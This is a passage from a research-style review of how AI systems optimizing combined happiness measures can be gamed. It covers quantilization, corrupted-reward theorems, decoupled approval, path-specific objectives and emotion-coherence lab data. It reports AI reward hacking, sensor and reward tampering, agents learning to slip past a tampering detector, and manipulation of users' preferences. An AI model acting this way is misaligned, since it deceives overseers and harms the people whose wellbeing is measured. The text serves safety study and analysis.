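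The minimum does help more than the average with heavy-tailed errors. If each error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, as before, the average of four independent errors has about a one in 16,000 chance of exceeding 10. The minimum exceeds 10 only if all four errors do, which has a probability of one in a trillion. This advantage depends on the errors being independent.

### What caution costs

The expected minimum of four independent standard normal errors is about −1.03, so the minimum rule makes a typical action look worse than it is. This does no harm if every action loses the same amount, but otherwise it can favor an action that has been measured more precisely. Suppose a person is choosing between a familiar routine, measured so often that its score of zero is nearly exact, and a new activity that is really one unit better. With four readings, the new activity scores −0.03 on average,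 slightly below the routine. With ten, it scores −0.54. The minimum is also noisier than the average, with an error variance of 0.49 compared with 0.25 for four readings, so taking the lowest of four is about as precise as averaging two.

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) considers two actions with almost the same estimated value and concludes that the slightly worse one is the more sensible choice if the better one is much less certain. The paper's method trains several language models on separate parts of the data and favors answers to which all of them give a reasonable probability. The paper proves that this method needs enough data only about a good way of behaving. Methods without such caution need data about every way of behaving, since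 an optimizer may pick one that looks good only because nobody has examined it. The paper also finds that the best number of models is the smallest that guarantees enough caution.

A single broken sensor is a bigger problem. If an electrode comes loose and reads −4 all day, the average of four measures drops by about the same amount for every action, so the ranking barely changes. But the minimum is −4 for nearly every action, so the optimizer learns almost nothing from it. Using the second-lowest measure would solve this, but in the earlier gaming example it would reduce the effort needed from 20 to 11, because the optimizer could ignore the brain signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a related result about majority votes. If at most *q* observations of the same thing can be wrong, and the correct ones agree exactly,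 more than 2*q* observations are enough to recover the truth. A majority vote can't correct errors from a common cause, because all the observations are then wrong.

Results also depend heavily on standardization. Suppose a walk raises someone's mood rating by one point and slows their pulse by three beats per minute. If ratings usually vary by 2 points and pulses by 10 beats, the standardized gains are 0.5 and 0.3, so the score is the pulse's 0.3. If researchers instead standardize the pulse using people whose heart rates vary by only 5 beats, its gain becomes 0.6 and the score is the rating's 0.5. With an average, rescaling only changes the weights. The geometric mean, which some official well-being indices use, is a compromise between the average and the minimum.

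Finally, taking the minimum can hide real gains if one measure is unrelated to happiness. Suppose one of four measures is talking speed, which varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An action that raises the other three measures by 2 has an expected average of 1.5 but an expected minimum of about zero. Raising them by 4 would still leave the expected minimum at about zero. Similarly, a contented evening might get a low overall score because it scores low on a measure of wanting. Letting one low score decide the result makes sense when the measures cover separate parts of a good life, but not when they all measure the same feeling.

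### The worst case over everything that fits the evidence

The minimum of the measures is the lowest value that any weighted average of them could take, so taking the minimum is the right rule for someone who knows that happiness is such an average but knows nothing about the weights. A more general approach is to take a measure that tracks happiness reasonably well under ordinary conditions and consider every target consistent with that fact.

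*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy is *r*-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation of *r* over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy because faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stay stuck.

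Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst reward with the given correlation:

max over policies π, min over *r*-correlated rewards *R*, of the average *R* under π

They solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way to see the answer. Standardize the proxy *P* and the true reward *R* so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, which they call the reference policy. Every *R* that fits can then be written as

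*R* = *r* · *P* + √(1 − *r*²) · *W*

where *W* is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. *W* also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with *P* under the reference policy. Let *m* be the average of *P* under the new policy. An adversary who picks the true reward can't change *m*, but can make *W* low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. To find out how low, let *L* be the number of times more often that the new policy produces a given situation and action. The variance of *L* under the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence, χ², and the worst possible average of *W* is −√(χ² − *m*²). The policy should therefore maximize

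*r* · *m* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *m*²)

The first term is the gain the proxy predicts, and the second is a penalty for leaving familiar behavior. The penalty disappears if the proxy is perfect and grows as *r* falls. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed an objective with nearly the same form, but theirs penalizes all of χ², including the part of the change that moves toward higher proxy scores.

Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence instead, which rises much less when a policy makes a rare action more common. Suppose the reference policy does something once in a billion times and the new policy does it once in a thousand. The KL divergence is then only about 0.013, while χ² is about 1,000. A χ² penalty prevents a policy from earning an enormous score on rare occasions almost unpenalized, because *m* can never exceed √χ².

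Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should cover the situations a policy leads to, as well as its individual actions. In their diabetes simulation, a policy gives slightly less insulin each time. Each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a system that nudged someone's mood a little every day might eventually move it far from normal.

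The guarantee doesn't hold in places the reference policy never visits. The correlation gives no information about the true reward there, so that reward could be anything and the worst case has no limit. In theory *L* is infinite in those places, and the penalty keeps the policy out. In practice a neural network has to estimate *L*, and Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered such places, partly because the network had too little training. They excluded those runs from their worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. For happiness, the unfamiliar places would include any drug or brain implant that nobody has tried. The method can only avoid these, even the ones that would help.

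Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose *r*. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, choosing 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for diabetes. *Pessimism's Paradox* argues that more caution isn't always safer, because very conservative training on existing data can make a model more prone to gaming when it later learns by trial and error.

### Quantilization

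Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method she called quantilization, which limits the search and leaves the score unchanged. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of familiar actions, such as everything a human carer might do, weighted by how likely the carer is to do it. It sorts these actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

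*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example that shows why this helps. Two common options, each with a probability of 49%, have true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. A rare option, with a probability of 2%, has a true value of only 0.4 but the highest score, 0.64. A maximizer always picks the rare option and gets 0.4. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth by score picks the best option 80% of the time and the rare one 20% of the time, for an average true value of 0.80. Keeping the top half gives 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution. Keeping only the top hundredth gives 0.4, the same as the maximizer.

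No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Any harm that the score leaves out is therefore, on average, at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause, or ten times when choosing from the top tenth. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit.

Quantilization works better than combining measures when something can raise every measure at once but is rare in familiar behavior. Suppose carers use a euphoric drug that raises every measure on one day in a thousand. An optimizer maximizing the average or the minimum will use it every day. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of familiar behavior will use it on at most one day in a hundred, no matter how many measures it raises or how cheap it is.

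Good actions must also be common among the high-scoring ones. Everitt and colleagues assume that true rewards between 0 and 1 are spread fairly evenly over the possible states, and that a small fraction *f* of states have false readings. Picking at random among states that score above 1 − √*f* then loses at most 1 − (1 − √*f*)² compared with the best possible result. If *f* is 0.1%, that is about 0.06. In a small grid-world test, one tile gave a false reading of 1, while the good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning program got stuck on the false tile and earned almost no true reward. A quantilizer using the lowest of three cutoffs averaged 0.38 with one good tile and 0.74 with four, though results varied a lot between runs.

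The base distribution also has to be decent. If carers already sedate residents on 5% of days and sedation gets the highest scores, keeping the top tenth means sedating them half the time. Repetition also weakens the limit. If each step can become ten times as likely, a harm that takes five particular steps in a row can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization's guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Quantilization has the best guarantee if an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If what the score leaves out can be very good but only moderately bad, either plain optimization or plain imitation of the base distribution has a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizers beat optimizers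 in all three of Carey's simulated tasks but clearly beat imitation in only one.

Quantilization still needs a score to sort by, and combining measures can improve that score. The size of the improvement can be calculated with the formula from Liu and colleagues. With normally distributed scores, picking from the top tenth gives an *m* of about 1.75 and a χ² of 9. If the score is a single measure with as much error variance as happiness itself, the worst case is a loss of 0.48 standard deviations of happiness. If the score is an average of four such measures with independent errors, the worst case is a gain of 0.48. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the worst case is still a loss of 0.13. Picking from the top hundredth brings a worst-case loss of 1.9 even when the four measures have independent errors.

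## Theory: an optimizer that can act on the person being measured

The calculations for averages treated the error in each score as fixed for each option, so a search could find options whose errors happened to raise their scores but couldn't create such errors. An AI system that talks to someone every day, chooses what they see or adjusts their medication can create them, because it acts on the person who produces the scores. A low correlation between the measures' errors on ordinary days then offers little protection.

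### The routes from an action to a score

Happiness measures normally work because of a chain of causes:

action → circumstances → feeling → measures

A system arranges a visit from an old friend, the visit cheers someone up, and the good mood raises their rating, makes them smile, and changes their pulse and brain activity. Other routes skip part of the chain:

- action → one measure. A beta blocker slows the pulse, or coaching raises the rating.
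- action → brain state → all the measures. The action triggers whatever normally carries a feeling to the face, the voice and the questionnaire, but without the feeling.
- action → feeling → measures. A euphoric drug improves someone's mood while their circumstances stay the same. A good therapist can do this too.
- action → standards → rating. Someone comes to expect less of life and gives the same week a higher rating.

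Combining measures protects fairly well against coaching and beta blockers, but not against a change in the brain that affects every measure at once. Finding out whether any real drug or electrode does this requires clinical evidence.

Raising the scores without changing the person's circumstances is sometimes legitimate. If happiness is purely a feeling, the euphoric drug has made the person happier, and the scores should rise. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement is also part of happiness will disagree. But if an action raises the scores without changing how the person feels, the higher scores are wrong on either view.

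Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing states from intervening to change them. When a regulator sets a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, the goal and the metric become independent, even if the regulator understands the system perfectly. Someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills can run into a related problem, since enough windmills will change the wind.

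A small model shows how this differs from noise. Suppose a person's feeling varies around zero with a variance of 1. The feeling drives a brain state that matches it with an error variance of only 0.01. The brain state then drives four measures, each with independent noise of variance 1. Researchers would find an error correlation of about 0.01 and conclude that the measures' errors were practically independent. Without intervention, the brain state reaches 5 on about one day in three million, and the expected feeling on such a day is 4.95. An optimizer that sets the brain state to 5 directly gets the same scores immediately, but the expected feeling stays at zero. Adding fifty more measures would only measure the brain state more precisely.

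In adversarial Goodhart, another agent chooses how to raise the score. When a company rewards an AI system for the happiness scores of the company's customers, it also rewards the system for finding causes of those scores that the company left out of its causal diagram.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a formal test for when an agent has an incentive to control a variable. The agent has this incentive if choosing its effect on the variable separately from all its other effects would change its reward. In a causal diagram, the incentive can exist only if arrows lead from the agent's action to the variable and from there to the reward.

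When the reward is a happiness score, a person's feelings pass this test, as they should, but so do their brain state, their standards and each individual measure. Adding measures only adds arrows to the diagram. Replacing the average with the minimum leaves the diagram unchanged, although it can make some routes harder for the optimizer to use.

### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Everitt and colleagues study this problem in a model where an agent moves between states. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C* turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

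observed(*s*) = *C*ₛ(true(*s*))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes an agent that sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the state and the true reward. In many states the two rewards may be the same. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. For happiness, the true reward would be how happy the person is, and the observed reward would be the combined score. Failure is measured by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knew everything about its world.

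Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Wherever the original world has a true reward of *x*, the mirror world has 1 − *x*, and its corruption function produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same in both, and its true rewards over *t* steps in the two worlds add up to *t*. Let *B* be the most and *W* the least that any policy could earn in the original world, and suppose the agent earns *g*. Its regret there is *B* − *g*. In the mirror world the best policy earns *t* − *W* and the agent earns *t* − *g*, so its regret is *g* − *W*. The two regrets add up to *B* − *W*, so at least one of them is (*B* − *W*)/2 or more. Choosing the original world with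 the largest possible *B* − *W* proves the theorem.

For example, suppose a carer can offer someone either a walk, which scores 0.3, or a pill, which scores 0.9, each day. If the scores are accurate, the pill is better by 0.6. In the mirror world, the walk is really worth 0.7 and the pill 0.1, so the walk is better by 0.6. Always offering the pill loses nothing if the scores are accurate, but loses 0.6 a day in the mirror world. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of 0.3 a day in either case, and no policy has a better worst case.

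The theorem shows that any guarantee needs an assumption about how the scores can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, and nobody believes that every kind of corruption is equally plausible.

A second theorem in the paper is more troubling because its assumptions seem favorable to the agent. Only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can move freely without getting trapped. The theorem covers an agent that maximizes the observed reward and another that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. The second agent has the right goal, but it can't find out which states are corrupt, so the state that looks best on the evidence may be one of them. Telling an AI system to care about happiness itself, and to treat ratings and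 smiles only as evidence of it, therefore doesn't solve the problem if the system has no other evidence.

### Five observers and one brain

In both theorems, the agent learns about a state only while it is in that state. If the shower gives a false reward, the robot can't check it against information from another state. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state while in another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

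This is the setting for the majority-vote result from the previous section. If at most *q* states give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can check from more than 2*q* different states. Checking from a single state known to be safe is also enough.

With *q* = 2, five observers are enough. Suppose the true value of a week on a euphoric drug is 0.1, and two corrupt observers report 0.9. The other three report 0.1, so the majority vote gives 0.1. In general, when three observers give the same value, at least one of them must be reliable, so the value is correct. Four observers would not be enough, because they might split two against two.

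By analogy, the five observers could be a mood rating, a smile, a tone of voice, a pulse reading and a brain signal, all from the person taking the drug. If one brain state can push all five to 0.9, they will agree on the wrong value. The theorem then requires *q* = 5 and so at least eleven observers, including six that the brain state can't affect. Adding more measures from the same brain doesn't help, because each new observer is also a possible source of false reports. The analogy is loose because the observers in the theorem are states from which an agent gets information, not the instruments it uses. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that, in their model, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

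Their result still contains a good argument for combining evidence. They conclude that agents with several sources are probably the safest, and compare them to people, who learn what matters from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents. These sources are useful because they let an agent judge a situation from outside it. By the same reasoning, a sober person's opinion of the drug, or a friend's, is more useful than a sixth instrument attached to the person taking it.

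But someone has to protect the outside view from the optimizer. An optimizer that can also change what the person thinks when sober, or win over the friend, can corrupt those observers too. Everitt and colleagues intended the assumption for faulty sensors, and they say that human irrationality and misjudgment probably call for different assumptions.

### Holding the person's state fixed in the score

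Other researchers leave the measure as it is and try to remove the incentive to tamper with the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down what it should be like and easy to harm it on purpose. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action *a*, the designers work out

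score(*a*, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default action)

In the simplest test, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The new method calculates every score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent will take the short way.

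This is hard to apply to happiness because the feeling is both the target and the thing to protect. If designers treat the feeling as delicate, the system gets no credit even for repairing someone's heating, since the repair raises the rating only by making the person feel better. They could instead give credit for raising the rating by improving the person's circumstances, but not by acting directly on the brain or the person's standards. The heating repair would then count and the euphoric drug would not. But this rule would also exclude antidepressants and talking therapy, which are legitimate ways to help someone by changing how they feel, and it could be read as either allowing or excluding a kind word.

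The method is also demanding for its designers, who need a causal diagram, a sensible default action and a way to observe the delicate part. For effects that unfold over several steps, they also need a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone can't identify the score.

Above all, the delicate part must be what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested their method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change. Moods respond to more things than tastes do, so an optimizer could harm someone's mood without any incentive to influence it.

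### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep human judgment but change which action the human judges. At each step, their system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the human about the other, and learns only from the answer. The human's approval must account for the action's long-term consequences, because the system looks only one step ahead.

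Suppose a person rates their approval of help at 0.6 and of a drug at 0.2, but adds 5 to every answer just after taking the drug. A system that asks about the action it has just taken gets 0.6 for help and 5.2 for the drug, so it learns to give the drug. Suppose the system instead chooses each action half the time and asks about an independently chosen one. Help is then rated 0.6 after help and 5.6 after the drug, for an average of 3.1. The drug is rated 0.2 after help and 5.2 after the drug, for an average of 2.7. Help stays 0.4 ahead no matter how often the system gives the drug, because the drug inflates both averages equally.

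The experiments used a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. Agents given standard training tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. The two versions of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and earned 13.7 and 11.9. An agent trained on rewards it couldn't touch also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, and earned 14.8. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

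Uesato and colleagues also tried a tampering detector, which penalized suspected tampering and ended the episode when tampering seemed fairly certain. The detector had worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but an agent trained with it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. Adding a detector to a set of happiness measures could fail in the same way.

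The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, since some actions raise approval specifically for themselves. If people who take the drug come to approve of the drug and nothing else, help always gets 0.6, while the drug gets 0.2 + 5*p* on average, where *p* is how often the system gives it. The drug scores higher once *p* is above 8%. Below 8%, learning still pushes the system away from the drug. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some protection of this kind exists when self-promoting actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

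Unlike the path-specific method, decoupled approval leaves room for therapy, because a person can approve of it in advance. But it relies on people's predictions of what will make them happy and doesn't learn from whether those predictions come true. If someone would love sailing but has no idea that they would, their approval won't reveal it, though their smile on the boat might.

### When the person's standards change

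Asking in advance also means that the person's earlier judgment overrides any later one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this choice in a model where each reward depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, and the same event may have different rewards in different states.

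In their main example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one 100 points. For a system that maximizes Bob's reward as he experiences it, the total is zero after the second showing and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases where the influence is irreversible. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence them.

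Looking less far ahead doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait pays off immediately and costs trust later, so it appeals most to a system that considers only the next click. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes the person easier to satisfy |
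| The person at the end | Winning the person over at the end excuses everything before it |
| The person at the start | The system holds the person to old wishes, however unhappy they become |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help the person improve on that, and can still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on how they change | Often only inaction is allowed |
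| The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is allowed |

A system that maximizes happiness scores day by day falls in the first row. The third row has problems too, though it sounds safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate it if he becomes one. A system that optimizes for his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

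The last row is their own proposal. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. The system then picks an acceptable policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This resembles the threshold rule for combining measures, but applied to versions of a person. It allows therapy or teaching that every version would welcome. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because the two Bobs disagree.

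Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose a system lowers someone's expectations by three points, and the person's rating rises by three. The system may have taught them to enjoy what they have, or it may have persuaded them that they deserve nothing better. A formula that uses only the ratings can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to judge which of them is help.

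This problem concerns judgments more than feelings. A hedonist could reply that only Bob's pleasure matters, not his approval. That would settle whose standards to use, but the system would still have to find out how much pleasure Bob feels, and it could still tamper with the evidence.

### Whether any guarantee covers unlimited access

More recent work gives good reason to worry about this influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), laboratory studies show that talking to AI systems changes people's beliefs, often at least as much as talking to a human who is not an expert persuader. People who use the systems longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find them persuasive, and training on user feedback could strengthen the effect. Some language models have already learned to manipulate simulated users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized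 Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want toward its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them. This is less strict than banning all influence, but someone has to choose the baseline and the limit, and measure the preferences. The paper cites decades of research showing that how people are asked about their preferences changes their answers. If the optimizer can also affect those answers, the limit may stop working without anyone noticing.

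The proofs from 2025 and 2026 are narrower. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards if it looks only one step ahead and relies on an overseer's approval for everything after that. The agent can still have an incentive to control the immediate state and the approval itself, for example by changing someone's mind within a single step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its own reward so that every future reward is high. Under the paper's assumptions, rewiring beats every course of action without tampering. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) has complete proofs only for agents that take their evaluation as given. For agents that can degrade the evaluation, it offers conjectures and a partial analysis.

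*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) comes closer to the guarantee that happiness measures would need, because it defines harm by what happens to a person rather than by what the person reports. In its small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned. The system has two steps to serve each request, and it scores each action by how much harm the system could still avoid afterwards. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, delaying does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so delaying scores only 0.2. If any actions score at least 0.5, the system must choose among them, and here replacing the water is the only one.

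When an action affects several people, only the lowest of their scores counts. Balogh proves that no reward for doing something else, however large, can override this veto. Multiplying the reward by a care score would fail once the reward was large enough. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

But the proof assumes that designers have listed the possible harms in advance, that the system can observe the person's true state, and that later training can't remove the veto. Thirst in a simulation meets those conditions, but happiness doesn't meet the second because nobody can observe it directly. Balogh also offers no guarantee outside the worlds that the designers have described.

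None of these results covers an optimizer with unlimited access to the person. Such an optimizer could fix every rating, smile and brain signal at its maximum in every situation, and Uesato and colleagues point out that nothing can be learned from feedback that never changes. All the positive results rely on something the optimizer can't tamper with, such as a safe state, an honest majority of observers or a protected veto. A set of happiness measures would need something similar, but it isn't clear what that could be if all the measures come from the person the optimizer is acting on.

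## Laboratory studies: how far reports, faces, bodies and brains agree

The calculations so far used invented correlations. Psychologists have measured some real ones, mostly by showing people emotional films in a laboratory. They use "coherence" to mean how closely a person's reported feeling, expression and physiology move together. Most wanted to find out what an emotion is, but their results also help show which measures of happiness are worth combining.

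### The standard experiment

A volunteer watches a film a few minutes long, with funny, sad and dull stretches, and turns a dial to show how amused, sad or pleasant they feel at each moment. A camera records their face, and trained coders later use a similar dial to rate the emotion they see in it. Some laboratories instead use electrodes over the smiling and frowning muscles. Other sensors record heartbeats and sweating.

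In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) review two decades of such experiments. They prefer the dial to a questionnaire after the film because memory distorts later answers. To check whether turning a dial disturbs the feeling, the researchers compared volunteers with and without one and found that their faces and bodies reacted about the same.

The experiment produces one value per second for each measure. Researchers correlate two measures, then repeat this after shifting one against the other in one-second steps, up to ten seconds in either direction, because sweating can lag behind a smile. They usually keep the largest of the 21 correlations. Stress hormones are too slow for this method, since cortisol in saliva takes at least five minutes to respond.

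These correlations are within one person, and they can differ completely from correlations between people. Suppose Ana's amusement at three moments is 2, 6 and 3, and her smile measures 1, 3 and 1.5. Ben's amusement is 1, 3 and 1.5, and his smile measures 4, 8 and 5. Within each person, smiling and amusement are perfectly correlated. But Ana is more amused than Ben at every moment and smiles less, so comparing the two would suggest that people who smile more are less amused. An AI system trying to cheer up one person over time depends on the within-person correlation, while a government comparing citizens depends on the between-person correlation.

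### Amusement and sadness, second by second

Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds*, ran the best-known experiment of this type. They showed 59 female American students a film with an amusing scene, a sad one and another amusing one. Reported feelings and facial expressions were closely related, with average correlations of 0.73 for amusement and 0.74 for sadness. Reports were much less closely related to bodily responses. Reported amusement correlated at 0.51 with skin conductance, a measure of sweating, and at 0.22 with a combination of heart and circulation measures. For sadness, the correlations were −0.39 and 0.00.

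In this film, higher skin conductance, which reflects more sweating, went with more amusement and less sadness. In a later experiment with photographs, described below, skin conductance rose when people felt worse. A happiness score calibrated on the film would therefore have given skin conductance the wrong sign for the photographs.

In the 2005 experiment, volunteers who felt more amused showed a closer link between face and body, but stronger sadness had no such effect. Later results on intensity are mixed. Brown and colleagues (2020) found more agreement between reports and bodies during a highly emotional clip than during three milder ones, but Mauss and colleagues list three other studies that found no effect of intensity. Even a real effect may not mean that the measures are more accurate when feelings are strong. Strong films make feelings vary more, which can raise the correlation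 between measures even if their errors stay the same. For example, if two measures each have an error variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5 when feelings have a variance of 1 and 0.8 when feelings have a variance of 4.

### Agreement across studies

Nine studies met the 2024 review's standards, with between 56 and 186 participants each. The table shows seven of them. The correlations are averages over the emotional parts of each study, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

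| What people did | Participants | Report and behavior | Report and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched an amusing and sad film | 59 US students | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Watched an amusing film | 125 US students | 0.68 | not measured |
| Watched a sad film | 120 US adults | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Watched a film and gave a stressful speech | 160 US adults | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Discussed an upsetting film with a stranger | 186 US students | 0.13 | 0.09 |
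| Watched pleasant and unpleasant films | 79 Cypriot students | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Watched films meant to evoke four emotions | 56 Japanese adults | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Across the US studies, the average correlation is 0.49 for behavior and 0.28 for the body. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 24% for behavior and 8% for the body.

Agreement was weakest when other people were involved. In the fourth study in the table, by Zerwas and colleagues (2023), the correlation between reports and behavior fell from 0.49 during the film to 0.17 during the speech, which the volunteers expected a friend and a panel of judges to watch. The correlation between reports and skin conductance fell from 0.41 to about zero. Movement and the difficulty of the task may explain part of this, but people also control their expressions around others. The weaker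 agreement is a problem for any measure calibrated on people watching a screen alone, because much of ordinary happiness involves other people.

The high Japanese figure for the body is less impressive than it looks. Saito and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same recordings in two ways. The average correlation between how aroused people felt and their skin conductance ranged from −0.08 to 0.20 across films when they kept the signs of the correlations, and from 0.44 to 0.62 when they ignored them. If the sign doesn't count, the largest of 21 correlations will usually be well above zero even for unrelated signals, especially slow-moving ones. A supposedly neutral film of abstract shapes scored 0.60 by this method, though it may not have been neutral, since the volunteers found it about as unpleasant as a scene in which a boy's father has just died. As a stricter test, the reviewers suggest pairing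 one person's ratings with another person's pulse to see whether the correlation is any lower.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Brown and colleagues, who combined eight bodily measures and ignored whether correlations were positive or negative, found correlations with reported feeling from 0.17 to 0.60 among 63 adults. Their sample included experienced meditators, whose reports and heartbeats agreed most, followed by dancers and then by people with neither kind of training. Zerwas and colleagues, who kept the sign, found correlations between report and behavior during the film from −0.72 to 0.92. For someone at the bottom of that range, a smile tends to accompany a worse feeling, perhaps because they are masking it. An average that counts smiles as evidence of happiness would score that person's worst moments too high, and a system that asks a human whenever the measures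 disagree would ask constantly. Designers could calibrate the score separately for each person, but that would require the person's own ratings, so the other measures would no longer be an independent check on self-report.

### Positive emotions in the body and the face

Happiness is harder to measure from the body than fear or anger. *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* (Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues, 2022) combined 180 studies, with 6,546 participants, of eleven emotions, including amusement, awe, contentment, gratitude, pride and sexual desire. On average, these emotions produced either no increase in bodily activity or a weak and highly variable one. The studies differed so much that the researchers describe their conclusions as hypotheses for future work to test.

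*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues (2018) could not confirm that each emotion has its own bodily pattern. The article describes a rougher distinction, in which heart rate and facial muscles respond more to whether a feeling is pleasant, and sweating and pupil size respond more to how strong it is.

Facial expressions match reported feelings better than bodily measures do, but how well they match depends on the emotion and the setting. According to *Faking It Isn't Making It*, people are more likely to smile when they are happy than when they aren't, but the relationship is weak and variable. In an experiment with 61 German women, ratings of how funny jokes and cartoons were typically correlated at 0.71 with smiling. In a study of 31 people, joy correlated at only 0.24 with smiles and 0.14 with laughter. People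 also laugh from embarrassment or relief. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one. It also describes volunteers who watched a scene from the horror film *The Shining*. Of the 14 who reported only disgust, one showed the expression that a standard coding system predicts for it, and none of the 11 who reported surprise showed the one predicted for surprise.

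Still, faces carry more information than a count of smiles captures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 separate dimensions of what people said they felt, despite what the researchers call massive individual differences in experience. Even weak relationships can show up in a sample that large, so this doesn't mean anyone can read one person's happiness from one face.

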